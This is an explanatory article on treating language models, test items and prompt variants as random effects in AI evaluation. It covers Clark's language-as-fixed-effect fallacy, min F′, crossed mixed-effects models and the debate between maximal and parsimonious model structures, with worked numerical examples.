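# Models and Stimuli as Random Effects in AI Evaluation and Interpretability

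## The fixed-effect fallacy and where it came from

A typical study of language models uses a handful of trained models and a few hundred test questions to draw a conclusion about something much larger, such as language models as a class or "reasoning". Statisticians normally model the items in such samples as random effects, so that the variation among them counts towards the uncertainty of the result. Psychologists have treated their human participants this way since the first half of the twentieth century, but they were much slower to do so for the words and sentences those participants read. In 1973 the psycholinguist Herbert Clark argued that this omission was producing false findings across his field, and he named the mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. AI researchers face the same problem with both their test questions and their models.

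### One result, four claims

Suppose a team writes 200 logic puzzles of a new kind and gives them to one language model, which solves 156, or 78%. People who cite that result might mean any of four things.

The team might mean that this model solves 78% of these 200 puzzles. It has tested every puzzle the claim covers, so the choice of puzzles adds no uncertainty. The model's output can still vary, because language models usually generate text partly at random and may solve a puzzle on one run and fail it on the next. The team can account for this variation by running each puzzle several more times.

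They might mean that this model solves about 78% of puzzles *of this kind*. The 200 puzzles then stand for all those the team could have written. A different 200 would have given a somewhat different score, and to support the claim the team needs to estimate how different. They also need to define "this kind", since a team that wrote only short puzzles has learned little about long ones. Extra runs of the same 200 puzzles can't provide the estimate or the definition.

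They might mean that language models in general solve such puzzles. The model is then a sample of one, and its results can't show how much models differ from one another, however many puzzles it solves. To support this claim, they need enough puzzles and several models that can plausibly represent the rest.

Or they might mean only that *some* model can do this. One model that solves such a puzzle is enough to show that, once the team has ruled out a lucky guess and a memorised answer. Similarly, a single stimulus can be a counterexample to a claim that something is always the case, as *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, a post on the blog Psychological Statistics, points out. If a critic has said that no language model can solve such a puzzle, one solved puzzle is enough to prove the critic wrong, without a random sample of models or puzzles.

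All four claims are respectable. The trouble starts when a team has the evidence for the first and writes up the third.

### What "fixed" and "random" mean

An *item*, or stimulus, is one test question, sentence or scenario that a researcher gives to a model. A *prompt variant* is one of several wordings or formats of the same item, such as a puzzle with its answer options lettered instead of numbered. A *model instance* is one trained network, defined by its architecture (the layout of its computing units), its initial parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its training data. Two networks that start from different random parameters are two model instances, even if the rest of their training is identical.

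A *factor* is something that can vary in a study, such as the item, the prompt variant or the model instance. Its *levels* are the particular items, variants or instances that the researcher tests. A factor is a *fixed effect* when the claim is only about the tested levels, and a *random effect* when the claim is about a larger population that the tested levels represent. For the same data from the puzzle study, the puzzles are a fixed effect if the claim is about those 200 and a random effect if it is about puzzles of that kind.

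The *standard error* does change. It measures how far an estimate would typically fall from the true value if the team repeated the study with a new sample of whatever it treats as sampled. If the puzzles are the sample, the standard error of the 78% is √(0.78 × 0.22 / 200), or about 2.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 72% to 84%. If the puzzles are fixed, only the model's run-to-run randomness contributes to the standard error, which is zero for a model that always gives the same answer to a given puzzle. For a claim about language models in general, the team can't calculate a standard error from a single model.

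Choosing the wrong unit of analysis is an old and easy mistake. Gelman (2005), in *Analysis of variance*, describes an industrial experiment that applies each of four treatments to five machines and measures each machine six times. An analyst can average a treatment's 30 measurements directly, or average each machine's measurements first and then average the five results. Both methods give the same estimate, but its standard error would have 29 degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of independent pieces of information behind an estimate) under the first method and 4 under the second. If the machines differ at all, the second is right, because the six measurements of each machine are not independent.

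The words "fixed" and "random" themselves are a mess. Gelman lists five definitions that he has seen in use and calls them incompatible:

1. A fixed effect is constant across individuals, and a random effect varies.
2. An effect is fixed if the researcher is interested in those particular levels, and random if the interest lies in the population behind them.
3. An effect is fixed when the sample exhausts the population, and random when the sample is a negligible part of it.
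4. An effect is random if the analyst assumes it to be the realised value of a random variable.
5. Analysts estimate fixed effects by least squares, and random effects by shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards the average of its group.

The second definition is the one that matches the four claims above, because it ties the label to the scope of the claim. Gelman notes that under it an effect can switch from fixed to random when the researcher's goal changes, even if the data and design stay the same. He imagines five medical treatments that everyone believes to be the only ones, until somebody discovers that they belong to a larger family. In his framework, the estimates for the five don't change, but the variance among them is now used to describe the treatments that the study did not include. The language researchers Meuffels and van den Bergh (2005) also choose between fixed and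 random according to the aim of the research. In their example, one class learns writing by a new method under an inspiring teacher, while another learns by the old method under a teacher who is close to retirement and no longer cares. Comparing the two classes cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of the teacher. The solution is to use several teachers for each method and treat them as a random factor, unless the researcher wants to study teaching style, in which case it becomes a fixed factor of its own.

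Gelman prefers the terms "constant" and "varying" effects to both words. One commentary published with his paper, *Discussion of "Analysis of variance"*, questions whether avoiding the older terms is always wise, since someone still has to decide how to regard the treatments in a given study. Another agrees with Gelman that the distinction comes down to two targets of inference. It adds that economists who look for general laws in data on the US states tend to see the fifty states as part of a larger hypothetical population, although there are no others to sample. This view fits the second definition well and the third poorly. By the same reasoning, a team that tested every language model now on sale would still have to treat models as random if its claim extended to next year's models.

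### Two investigators, two lists of words

E. B. Coleman raised the problem for language research in 1964, and Clark made it famous in 1973 using Coleman's thought experiment. In it, two investigators want to know whether people respond differently to nouns and verbs. Each draws up a list of nouns and a list of verbs, tests a group of people on them and analyses the results in the usual way, with people as the random factor. The first investigator finds a statistically significant advantage for nouns. The second, using different nouns and verbs, finds a significant advantage for verbs.

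Both investigators did their arithmetic correctly. Each result may well be true of the words on that investigator's lists, and would probably replicate if a new group of people saw the same lists. But each investigator measured only the difference between a small set of nouns and a small set of verbs. They treated these words as if they were the whole language, so their statistics can't show whether the difference holds for nouns and verbs in general or only for the ones they picked.

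The natural response to two conflicting experiments is to run a bigger one. To see why more participants do not help, it is useful to write down where the variation comes from. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, set out the standard model for an experiment like this one. People differ in how strongly the word class affects them (call the variance τ²). Words differ in how quickly people respond to them, whatever their class (ω²). And every single response has some noise of its own (σ²). With *n* people and *m* words in each class, it follows that the variance of the measured difference between nouns and verbs is

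τ²/n + 2ω²/m + 2σ²/(nm).

Testing more people increases *n*, which shrinks the first and last terms but leaves the middle term unchanged because it doesn't contain *n*. Everyone sees the same words, so the chance effects of choosing those words remain however many people take part. Only a longer list of words reduces them.

The usual analysis misses this because it estimates uncertainty from how much the noun–verb difference varies between people. A lucky choice of words shifts that difference equally for everybody, so it adds no variation between people. The reported standard error therefore leaves out the middle term. It shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, but the true standard error does not.

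Some made-up but plausible numbers show how bad this gets. Suppose nouns and verbs do not differ at all on average, and an investigator uses 20 of each. Let the standard deviations be 20 milliseconds for people's sensitivity to word class, 30 for words and 100 for single responses. The formula then gives these results:

| People tested | Standard error in the usual analysis | Actual standard error | False positives at the 5% level |
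|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7.5 ms | 12.1 ms | 21% |
| 100 | 3.7 ms | 10.2 ms | 47% |
| 400 | 1.9 ms | 9.7 ms | 70% |

Adding participants makes false positives more likely. With 400 participants each, two investigators using separate lists would reach opposite, significant conclusions about one time in four, even though there is no real effect. A team makes the same mistake when it runs its 200 puzzles through a model a thousand times and then makes a claim about puzzles in general.

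Clark asked how many language researchers made this mistake and replied, in a line quoted by Meuffels and van den Bergh, "The answer, sad to say, is almost everyone." Thirty years after Clark's warning, the pair surveyed the experiments published in their own Dutch journal from 1979 to 2003 and called the results deplorable. The post on Psychological Statistics lists faces, voices, pictures and logic problems as stimuli that pose the same problem as words, and the psychologist Tal Yarkoni has since extended the argument well beyond stimuli.

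### F1, F2 and min F′

Psychologists of Clark's time tested differences with an F ratio. For two conditions, this is the squared difference between their averages, divided by an estimate of how large that squared difference would be by chance. A ratio near 1 means chance would explain the result. The threshold for significance is above 1 and depends on the degrees of freedom.

Researchers can estimate the denominator in two obvious ways. For the *by-subject* test, F1, the researcher averages each person's responses over the words in each condition, which gives one difference per person, and uses the spread between people. For the *by-item* test, F2, the researcher averages each word's responses over all the people and uses the spread between words. In the formula's terms, F1 divides by an estimate of τ²/n + 2σ²/(nm), which omits the variation between words, and F2 divides by an estimate of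 2ω²/m + 2σ²/(nm), which omits the variation between people.

Barr and colleagues recount that after Clark's paper, the normal convention in psycholinguistics was to run both tests and accept an effect if both were significant, even though Clark had not recommended this. A significant F1 means that either there is a real effect or the words differ among themselves, and a significant F2 means that either there is a real effect or people differ in their sensitivity to the condition. Since both words and people do differ, both tests can be significant when there is no effect.

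Clark's solution was to weigh the difference against both sources at once. His preferred statistic, F′ or "quasi-F", does this but is awkward to compute, so he also gave a lower bound for it that needs only the two familiar ratios. That bound is min F′. It puts the two denominators together:

min F′ = F1 × F2 / (F1 + F2).

If D is the difference, and V1 and V2 are the two estimates of chance variation, then F1 is D²/V1 and F2 is D²/V2. Dividing D² by V1 + V2 gives the formula for min F′. V1 + V2 contains both τ²/n and 2ω²/m, as it should, but it includes the noise term 2σ²/(nm) twice, which is one reason min F′ is conservative.

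Suppose an experiment has 20 people and 20 words, and every word appears in both conditions, so that each test has 1 and 19 degrees of freedom. Any F above 4.38 is then significant at the 5% level. If F1 is 8 and F2 is 6, both are significant, with p-values of about .01 and .02. But min F′ is 48/14, or 3.43. Its second degrees of freedom are (F1 + F2)² / (F1²/n2 + F2²/n1), where n1 and n2 are the error degrees of freedom of F1 and F2. Here that is about 37. The threshold for 1 and 37 degrees of freedom is 4.11, so the result is not significant (p is about .07). Although F1 and F2 are each significant, the researcher lacks adequate evidence that the effect would hold for new people *and* new words.

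When F1 and F2 are equal, min F′ is half of either, so in an experiment of this size both would have to reach about 8.2 for min F′ to be significant. When F1 is very large, min F′ is close to F2, so again, past a certain point, adding participants helps little because the words limit the test.

In real studies, F1 and F2 can give different results from min F′. In seminar slides on Clark's paper, Schuurman (2011) describes an experiment that used 48 sentences to test whether reading a sentence makes people later judge similar sentences as more grammatical. One of its main effects, which compared exact repetition of a sentence with repetition of its structure, was significant by F1 and marginal by F2, but not significant by min F′ (p = .195).

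### How large the error is

Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments to measure how often each test gave a false positive. In extreme cases, the error rates of F1 and F2, each used alone, were at least 10 times the intended rate, which is at least 50% when the intended rate is the usual 5%. Requiring both tests to be significant did not keep the rate at its intended level either.

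Those are extreme cases, and Barr and colleagues give a better idea of typical ones. For each setting, they simulated 100,000 experiments with 24 people and either 12 or 24 words, drawing the amounts of variation at random from a wide range. The runs below had no true effect, so a sound test at the 5% level should give a false positive 5% of the time.

| Test | Different words in each condition: 12 words | 24 words | Same words in both conditions: 12 words | 24 words |
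|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 alone | 42.1% | 33.9% | 17.6% | 13.9% |
| F1 and F2 both significant | 6.3% | 7.7% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| min F′ | 4.4% | 4.5% | 2.7% | 3.1% |

F1 alone is unusable when the two conditions use different words. The double criterion has no logical foundation, but its error rate is on average only a few percentage points too high. That rate rises as the word list gets longer, however, and adding words should not make a test less accurate.

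Min F′ and F′ can also miss real effects. Forster and Dickinson found both tests very conservative when words vary little or when people respond to the treatment similarly. In the simulations of Barr and colleagues with 24 words that differed between conditions, min F′ detected a real effect 33% of the time, against 40% for the double criterion, though some of that advantage comes from the double criterion's extra false positives. Forster and Dickinson suggested first testing whether words and people vary, then choosing the main test accordingly. Clark had already considered a similar proposal and thought it needlessly risky. Barr and colleagues agree with him, because a small experiment may fail to detect real variation between words, and the researcher would then drop the protection when it was needed. They instead recommend estimating the variation of people and words together in one mixed-effects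 model, a method that has become much more common relative to the F tests since about 2008.

### Can careful design make the problem go away?

Edward Wike and James Church objected to Clark's paper in the same journal in 1976. They argued, among other things, that experimenters hardly ever draw their words at random from a defined population, so using a statistic that assumes random sampling overstates what the study did. In their view, researchers establish generality by repeating the experiment with new materials. They were right about the sampling, and the point applies at least as strongly to AI test sets, whose developers mostly write or collect whatever items they can. It is less clear that the point supports treating words as a fixed effect. If a list of words is too haphazard to count as a random sample, researchers have reason to claim less about the language, but the standard error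 should still include the variation between words. Psychologists do not treat participants as a fixed effect just because they are rarely a random sample of humanity.

Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen (1999) gave a more constructive reply in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*. They agreed with Clark that significant results on F1 and F2 separately don't show that an effect generalizes across subjects and items together. But they argued that the by-subject F1 alone is the correct test in many experiments, because the researcher has already controlled the variation between items by matching or counterbalancing. They reported in a 2006 corrigendum that a programming error had made some of their min F′ degrees of freedom wrong, but the conclusions stood.

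Matching pairs each item in one condition with a similar item in the other, such as a noun with a verb of the same length and frequency. Counterbalancing puts every item in both conditions, with half the participants seeing it in one and half in the other. Both are meant to keep hard items from being concentrated in one condition. Good matching makes the term 2ω²/m small, while full counterbalancing removes it because each item's difficulty counts equally in both averages and cancels. F1 was wrong only because it left out this term, so it is fine to use when the term is gone.

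This argument is sound for differences in how hard items are, but it doesn't cover differences in how strongly they respond to the treatment. Suppose the team with the logic puzzles adds an irrelevant sentence to each one and compares the two versions. Every puzzle serves as its own control, so differences in difficulty no longer matter. But the extra sentence may make the model fail on some puzzles and have no effect on others, so the average drop still depends on which puzzles the team wrote. In the counterbalanced simulations, shown in the right-hand half of the second table, F1 alone still gave false positives 14% to 18% of the time. That is far better than 34% to 42%, but about three times what it should be. The exact figure depends on how much the treatment effect varies from item to item, which Barr and colleagues let range as widely as the noise in single responses. With more uniform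 items, the excess would be smaller. Raaijmakers returned to the subject in *A further look at the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (2003), which examines the case where only some items in a counterbalanced design show the effect, along with the case of partial matching.

The post on Psychological Statistics accepts the reply only in part, because matching, like any design that restricts the pool of items, also restricts the population to which the result applies. Nouns and verbs of equal length and frequency are a select group, so a difference between them may not exist in the language at large.

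So the reply of Raaijmakers and colleagues holds under two conditions. The items must be well matched or fully counterbalanced, and either the effect must be about the same size for every item or the claim must be limited to the items tested. Schuurman's slides give a rougher rule: F1 is adequate if the researcher has matched or counterbalanced the items carefully, and min F′ is safer if that was impossible or may not have worked well.

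Clark also pointed to a design that avoids the problem by giving each participant a separate random sample of words. Variation due to the choice of words then becomes part of the variation between participants, so the ordinary F ratio is correct. This is practical only with a very large pool of items. Researchers who studied people seldom had one, but a team that can generate logic puzzles with a program does.

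Stimuli do not always need to be treated as random effects. Some applied research concerns one particular set of materials, such as the questions on an official licensing exam, so the items are fixed. In other cases, the stimuli vary so little that one can represent them all. Psychological Statistics gives the example of a mass-produced chocolate bar.

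## The crossed mixed-effects model, step by step

Min F′ combines two separate tests to account for two sources of variation. A mixed-effects model estimates both sources, and the effect itself, in one fit to all the answers. *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items* (Baayen, Davidson and Bates, 2008) introduced many psycholinguists to the method and to lme4, the free software Bates developed for it. Textbooks of the time mostly covered nested data, such as pupils who each belong to only one classroom. Language experiments are usually *crossed*, meaning that all participants read the same words. Most AI evaluations are crossed too, because every model receives the same items.

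### The equation, term by term

Suppose the team with the 200 logic puzzles now has five models. Every model answers each puzzle twice, once in its plain version and once with an irrelevant sentence added. A right answer scores 100 and a wrong one 0, so the average score is the percentage of right answers. The team wants to know how much the extra sentence lowers the score.

The two fixed effects are β₀, the average score over both versions, and β₁, the average drop that the sentence causes. The variable x is +½ for the plain version and −½ for the padded one. If β₀ is 70 and β₁ is 5, the average score, β₀ + β₁x, is 72.5% for plain puzzles and 67.5% for padded ones.

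Models differ in ability and puzzles differ in difficulty. A *random intercept*, written Aₘ for model m and Bᵢ for item i, is how far that model or item lies above or below the average score. A model-item pair can also have its own offset, Cₘᵢ, for example if the model saw a similar puzzle in training.

The extra sentence also affects some models and puzzles more than others. A *random slope* is how much the effect for one model or item differs from the average effect, written aₘ for models and bᵢ for items. An average can hide much of this variation. *DEPART* (2026), an analysis of 7 models across 54 languages, examined how performance depends on how many pieces a model's tokenizer splits each word into. The average effect was close to zero because the effect was positive for some models and negative for others, and these cancelled out.

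The term cₘᵢ is the model-by-item interaction in the effect. It covers cases where the extra sentence throws one model off one puzzle, although that model isn't generally distractible and the puzzle doesn't generally trip up other models. The last term, e, is residual noise, the run-to-run randomness of a single answer. The full equation is

y = β₀ + Aₘ + Bᵢ + Cₘᵢ + (β₁ + aₘ + bᵢ + cₘᵢ)x + e.

If a model scores 8 points above average, a puzzle is 15 points harder than average, and their pair offset is +2, the model's expected score on that puzzle, averaged over the two versions, is 70 + 8 − 15 + 2 = 65. If the slopes are +3 for the model, +12 for the puzzle and −4 for the pair, the expected drop is 5 + 3 + 12 − 4 = 16 points. The model should therefore solve the plain version 73% of the time and the padded version 57% of the time.

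The aim isn't to pin down each of these offsets. The software estimates how widely each kind of offset is spread, which gives a *variance component* for each source: the part of the total variation that comes from models, from items, from their pairing or from noise. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, write out the same equation for people and the faces or words they respond to. In lme4 it becomes

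`lmer(score ~ x + (1 + x | model) + (1 + x | item) + (1 + x | model:item))`

The data file has one row per answer. In the formula, `score ~ x` specifies β₀ and β₁. In each bracket, `1` stands for the intercept, `x` for the slope, and the name after the bar for the unit across which they vary. The software also estimates the correlation between intercepts and slopes, since they may be related. For instance, weak models may be the most distractible.

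With one run per version, the team has to replace the last bracket with `(1 | model:item)`, because it has only one difference for each model and puzzle and can't tell whether an unusual difference is a stable quirk of that pair or a fluke. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) similarly points out that a benchmark study that uses a language model as the grader can't calculate its own noise level from one run.

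The coding of x changes what the estimates mean, so two papers can report different variance components for the same data. Judd and colleagues use +1 and −1, which makes every slope half the difference between conditions. With 0 and 1, the intercept variance describes only the spread in the condition coded 0.

The design determines which random slopes the model can include. According to Barr and colleagues, a unit needs a random slope for any factor that varies within that unit, provided there are several observations at each level. Every puzzle appears in both versions, so puzzles have slopes. If the team compared logic puzzles with arithmetic problems, no item could belong to both conditions. Item slopes would then be meaningless, and the item intercepts would affect the comparison directly, as they did with nouns and verbs.

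### Right and wrong answers

A straight-line equation can predict a score above 100 or below 0. The logistic version avoids this by modelling the log-odds of a right answer, where p is the probability of getting it right:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Aₘ + Bᵢ + Cₘᵢ + (β₁ + aₘ + bᵢ + cₘᵢ)x.

The model has no e term, because p already determines how much individual answers vary. In lme4, the command is `glmer` instead of `lmer`, with `family = binomial` added. *Examples of mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects and with binomial data* (2008) is an early guide to such models.

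The logistic version also changes the *estimand*, the quantity a study aims to estimate. An effect of 0.5 in log-odds raises a 50% score to 62%, but a 95% score only to 97%. The sentence could therefore have the same effect on every puzzle in log-odds but very different effects in percentage points. To report an average drop in points, a team has to convert the fitted values back to probabilities and average those over models and puzzles. In a balanced design, the linear equation gives the average drop directly, and the variance formula below holds for any distribution.

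### How uncertain is the average effect?

For each model, puzzle and run, the team subtracts the padded score from the plain one. The intercepts A, B and C are the same in both versions, so they cancel. What remains is

β₁ + aₘ + bᵢ + cₘᵢ + noise.

The estimated effect is the average of these differences over M models, N items and R runs. That average contains M separate draws of a, N draws of b, MN draws of c and MNR draws of noise. The variance of an average of k independent draws is the variance of one draw divided by k, and the variances of independent parts add up. So the variance of the estimated effect is

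τ²/M + ω²/N + γ²/(MN) + σ²/(MNR),

where τ² is the variance of the model slopes, ω² that of the item slopes, γ² that of the interaction, and σ² that of the noise in one difference (twice the noise in a single answer).

Now for some numbers, all in percentage points. Let the standard deviations be 6 for model slopes, 20 for item slopes, 25 for the interaction and 50 for the noise. A noise level of 50 is what the team would see if a model typically gave its usual answer to a puzzle about 85% of the time. With 5 models, 200 puzzles and one run, the four terms are

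36/5 + 400/200 + 625/1000 + 2500/1000 = 7.2 + 2.0 + 0.6 + 2.5 = 12.3,

and the standard error is the square root of that, 3.5 points.

A narrower claim needs fewer terms. If the claim is only about these five models, the model slopes are part of what the team wants to measure, and the first term drops out. The interaction term stays, because new puzzles would bring new quirks even for the same five models. If the puzzles are fixed too, only noise is left. Suppose the team observes a drop of 5 points:

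| The claim covers | Terms that count | Standard error | 95% interval for the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| These 5 models, these 200 puzzles | noise | 1.6 | 1.9 to 8.1 |
| These 5 models, puzzles of this kind | noise, interaction, items | 2.3 | 0.6 to 9.4 |
| Models of this kind, puzzles of this kind | all four | 3.5 | −1.9 to 11.9 |

The result is significant for the two narrower claims but not for the broadest one. Even the last interval is too narrow, because it is calculated as if the variance components were known, although the team has to estimate one of them from five models.

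Many AI studies have good reason to stop at the middle row. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats items and prompt variants as random but models as fixed, on the grounds that researchers usually choose their models deliberately and don't want to generalize to others. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also works at this level, dividing the variance of a score, or of the difference between two models' scores, into a part from the choice of questions and a part from random sampling of the answers.

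A larger sample shrinks only the terms that are divided by its size. With unlimited puzzles, every term but the first vanishes, and the standard error is 6/√5, or 2.7 points. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* describes the same limit for psychology, where the chance of detecting a real effect levels off at a maximum that may be low as one sample grows indefinitely. With five models, a t-test would detect a true 5-point drop only about 30% of the time, however many puzzles the team wrote.

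Extra runs help even less because they reduce only the last term. Unlimited runs would lower the standard error from 3.5 to 3.1. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured this limit for single models on a coding benchmark. Depending on the model, between 59% and 95% of the variance in scores was between problems, which repeated runs can't reduce. Removing all run-to-run noise would therefore shrink the standard error by 23% at best and by less than 3% at worst.

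The interaction between systems and items also matters in practice. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) broke down the variance in repeated runs of reasoning systems and found that these interactions were among the largest sources. Repeats accounted for only about 1%, but that figure seems to cover only shifts that affect a whole run. Variation between a system's answers to the same item on different runs should be part of the quarter of the variance that the analysis left unexplained.

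### Why a hundred models are not a hundred replications

If the team tested 100 models on the same puzzles and nearly all of them did worse on the padded ones, the models' agreement would partly reflect which puzzles the team happened to write. If an extra sentence is unusually distracting on those 200 puzzles, every model's drop is too large by the same amount. The 100 results are therefore not separate replications.

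With 100 models, the four terms add up to 2.5 and the standard error is 1.6 points. An ordinary t-test on the 100 drops, one per model, gives a standard error of only 0.7 points because, like F1, it leaves out the variation between items. If the true average drop were zero, this test would still find a significant effect about 37% of the time with 100 models and about 76% with 1,000. Adding models cannot bring the true standard error below 20/√200, or 1.4 points.

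The mistake is less serious with few models, because the models are then the main source of uncertainty. With five, the t-test's standard error would be 3.2 instead of 3.5. A separate problem is that the formula assumes independent draws, but models may resemble each other because they share training data or developers.

Mixed-effects software doesn't prevent this error by itself. Judd and colleagues found published studies that fitted a crossed design as if it were nested, with a separate set of items for each participant, which amounts to ignoring the variation between items. In their earlier *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), they complained that researchers seldom accounted for the sampling of stimuli, despite many warnings. One of their examples is measuring racial attitudes with photographs of a few particular people.

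### Why random intercepts are not enough

A paper may report "a mixed-effects model with random effects for models and items" and still have tested the wrong thing, because that description also fits an analysis with only random intercepts. Such an analysis accounts for differences in model ability and puzzle difficulty, which cancel in this design anyway, and assumes that the effect is the same for every model and every puzzle.

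In the worked example, an analysis with intercepts for models, puzzles and pairs but no slopes would pool all the variation in the effect as noise. It would divide the total by 1,000, the number of model–puzzle pairs, and give a standard error of 1.9 points instead of 3.5. The false-positive rate would be about 29% instead of 5%. With 2,000 puzzles, the standard error would be 0.6 points instead of the true 2.8, and the false-positive rate would be 67%.

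Barr and colleagues measured the problem in the simulations described earlier. They drew the variances of the intercepts, the slopes and the noise from the same range, 0 to 3, and allowed up to 5% of the answers to be missing. A second set of simulations included a true effect of 0.8. The "maximal" analysis has every random slope that the design allows. These are the results when each item appeared in both conditions:

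| Random effects in the analysis | False positives, 12 items | False positives, 24 items | Corrected power, 12 items | Corrected power, 24 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepts only | 44.0% | 49.8% | 37.9% | 53.1% |
| Intercepts and slopes (maximal) | 5.9% | 5.6% | 43.3% | 59.1% |

"Power" is the chance of detecting a real effect, and the correction adjusts for a test's excess false positives. Before correction, the intercepts-only analysis seems far better, with a power of 85% to 94%, but that advantage comes from declaring too many results significant. The analysis even did worse than F1 alone, which ignores items. Other ways of calculating the p-value didn't help. When the two conditions used different items, the false-positive rate was lower, at 10% to 11%, because the item intercepts then accounted for part of the variation that the test must allow for.

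The mistake was common. Barr and colleagues found 20 articles with mixed-effects analyses in about two and a half years of the *Journal of Memory and Language*. Six used only random intercepts without justifying the choice, six gave no information about their random effects, and only three used the maximal structure.

AI researchers risk repeating this. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) offers a template in R with random intercepts only. It adds that slopes may be needed if the condition varies within items. This is the case in most prompt experiments, so copying the code unchanged will usually give the wrong analysis. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect language models' judgements, fitted random intercepts for 12 models and for items. Models accounted for 2.6% of the variance and items for 6.6%. These small shares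 describe differences in average score, and models with similar averages may still react differently to the earlier messages. The study also checked its results with standard errors clustered by item and, separately, by model. Much like separate F2 and F1 tests, each check accounts for one source of variation and leaves out the other.

### The case for a simpler equation

Barr and colleagues advised researchers to keep the random-effects structure "maximal". Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) replied in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* that this loses power when the slopes barely vary. Their paper builds on *Parsimonious Mixed Models* (2015), which favours keeping only the variance components that the data support.

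They simulated 50 people who each responded to 20 items in both conditions, with a true effect of 25 milliseconds and a noise level of 300. When the slopes did not vary, the maximal analysis detected the effect 36% of the time, and the intercepts-only analysis detected it 46% of the time. Their false-positive rates were 3.0% and 5.1%, so the maximal analysis was stricter than intended. Barr and colleagues had run a similar worst case and thought the loss of power was minor.

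In a second simulation, Matuschek and colleagues varied the standard deviation of the slopes from 0 to 120. They started with the maximal analysis and removed terms as long as the fit did not become significantly worse, at a lenient significance level of 20%. This procedure had clearly more power than the maximal analysis up to a standard deviation of about 40. Its false-positive rate exceeded 5%, but not by much more than the maximal analysis's highest rate did. With 30 people and 10 items, the procedure kept its power advantage up to a standard deviation of about 90.

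They also argue that a researcher who wants more protection against false positives should set a stricter significance level, since an overloaded equation makes the test stricter by an unknown amount. They object to treating variance components as a nuisance because an average effect of zero may hide a reliable positive effect in half the people and a negative one in the other half.

The two camps disagree mainly about how much slopes vary in practice. Barr and colleagues let slopes vary as much as the noise does. In the second simulation of Matuschek and colleagues, the standard deviation of the slopes was never more than 40% of the noise's. Each camp's recommendation suits the amount of slope variation it assumed. *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension*, a study of how listeners learn to understand accented speech, describes "maximal" and "data-driven"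 as the field's two main philosophies.

For claims about models in general, the case for simplifying is weaker than it is in psycholinguistics. A typical AI study has a handful of models and hundreds of items, so the noise averages out but the variation in model slopes remains. In the worked example, the model slopes have a standard deviation of only 6, against 35 for the noise in a single answer, but they contribute 58% of the variance of the estimated effect. An F test for differences between the five models' slopes would miss them in about 42% of such studies at the 5% level, and in 23% at the lenient 20% level. The team would then drop the largest source of uncertainty because it had too few models to detect it. Using the data to decide whether to keep item slopes is safer, since 200 puzzles provide much better information about them.

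### What goes wrong in practice

A teaching example from Baayen and colleagues shows how fragile these estimates are. They constructed 18 response times from three people, three words and two conditions, with known offsets for each. The fitted effect was −18.9 milliseconds, very close to the true −19. But the software estimated the correlation between people's intercepts and slopes at −1.00, when the value in the data was −0.71. A correlation of exactly 1 or −1 usually means that the equation has more terms than the data can support. They removed the slopes after a test found no significant loss of fit (p = .23), and the standard error fell from 8.3 to 5.5. But they had built those slopes into the data, so the smaller standard error left out a real source of variation.

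The main problem is that a random factor with few levels gives an imprecise estimate of its standard deviation. With three words, Baayen and colleagues obtained a 95% interval of 6 to 141 milliseconds for the standard deviation of the word intercepts. Five models are not much better. If many teams repeated the puzzle study, each with five new models, 95% of their estimates of the model-slope standard deviation would lie between 0 and about 11, when the true value is 6.

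About one team in eight would get a between-model variance estimate of exactly zero. This happens when the models' average drops differ by no more than noise would explain. The software then sets the variance to zero, because it can't be negative. The reported standard error falls to about 2.3, the figure for a claim about these five models only, although the equation still lists models as random. Readers can't tell this from "random slopes for models" in the methods section, so the paper should report the estimated variances.

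Sometimes the software finds no stable solution. This is more likely with many random effects, few observations, or answers scored as right or wrong, especially when scores are close to 0% or 100%. Barr and colleagues suggest first checking for errors in the data, centring the predictors and allowing more iterations. If that fails, the researcher can drop the correlations between intercepts and slopes, which is written `(1 | model) + (0 + x | model)` in lme4. Dropping them had almost no effect on the error rates in Barr and colleagues' simulations. The slope for the effect under study should be among the last terms to remove. *ManyBabies 3*, a study of infant learning across many laboratories, began with a complex structure that did not converge, so the researchers removed random effects until it did, starting with the theoretically less important ones.

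The usual software assumes that intercepts and slopes are normally distributed, as did both camps' simulations, but items in AI tests may be distributed quite differently. Suppose the extra sentence has no effect on 96% of the puzzles but makes a model that always answered the other 4% correctly always get them wrong. The average drop is 4 points and the standard deviation of the item slopes is about 20, the same as in the worked example. The variance formula still holds, and the average over 200 puzzles is well-behaved. But "about 4 points, give or take 20" describes individual puzzles poorly, and a team with only 20 puzzles would have a 44% chance of including none of the affected ones.

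### Three remedies

*Satterthwaite degrees of freedom* widen the interval to allow for poorly estimated variances. In the puzzle study, the spread between models gives an estimate of 10.3, which includes the noise and the interaction. The spread between puzzles gives 5.1, which includes them again. The overlap is 3.1, so the variance is 10.3 + 5.1 − 3.1 = 12.3. (Min F′ omits the subtraction.) These three estimates have 4, 199 and 796 degrees of freedom. Satterthwaite's approximation for the total is

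12.3² / (10.3²/4 + 5.1²/199 + 3.1²/796) ≈ 5.7.

With so few degrees of freedom, the threshold is about 2.5 standard errors instead of 1.96, and the 95% interval for the 5-point drop runs from −3.7 to 13.7. The team would need to observe a drop of about 8.7 points to claim an effect on models in general.

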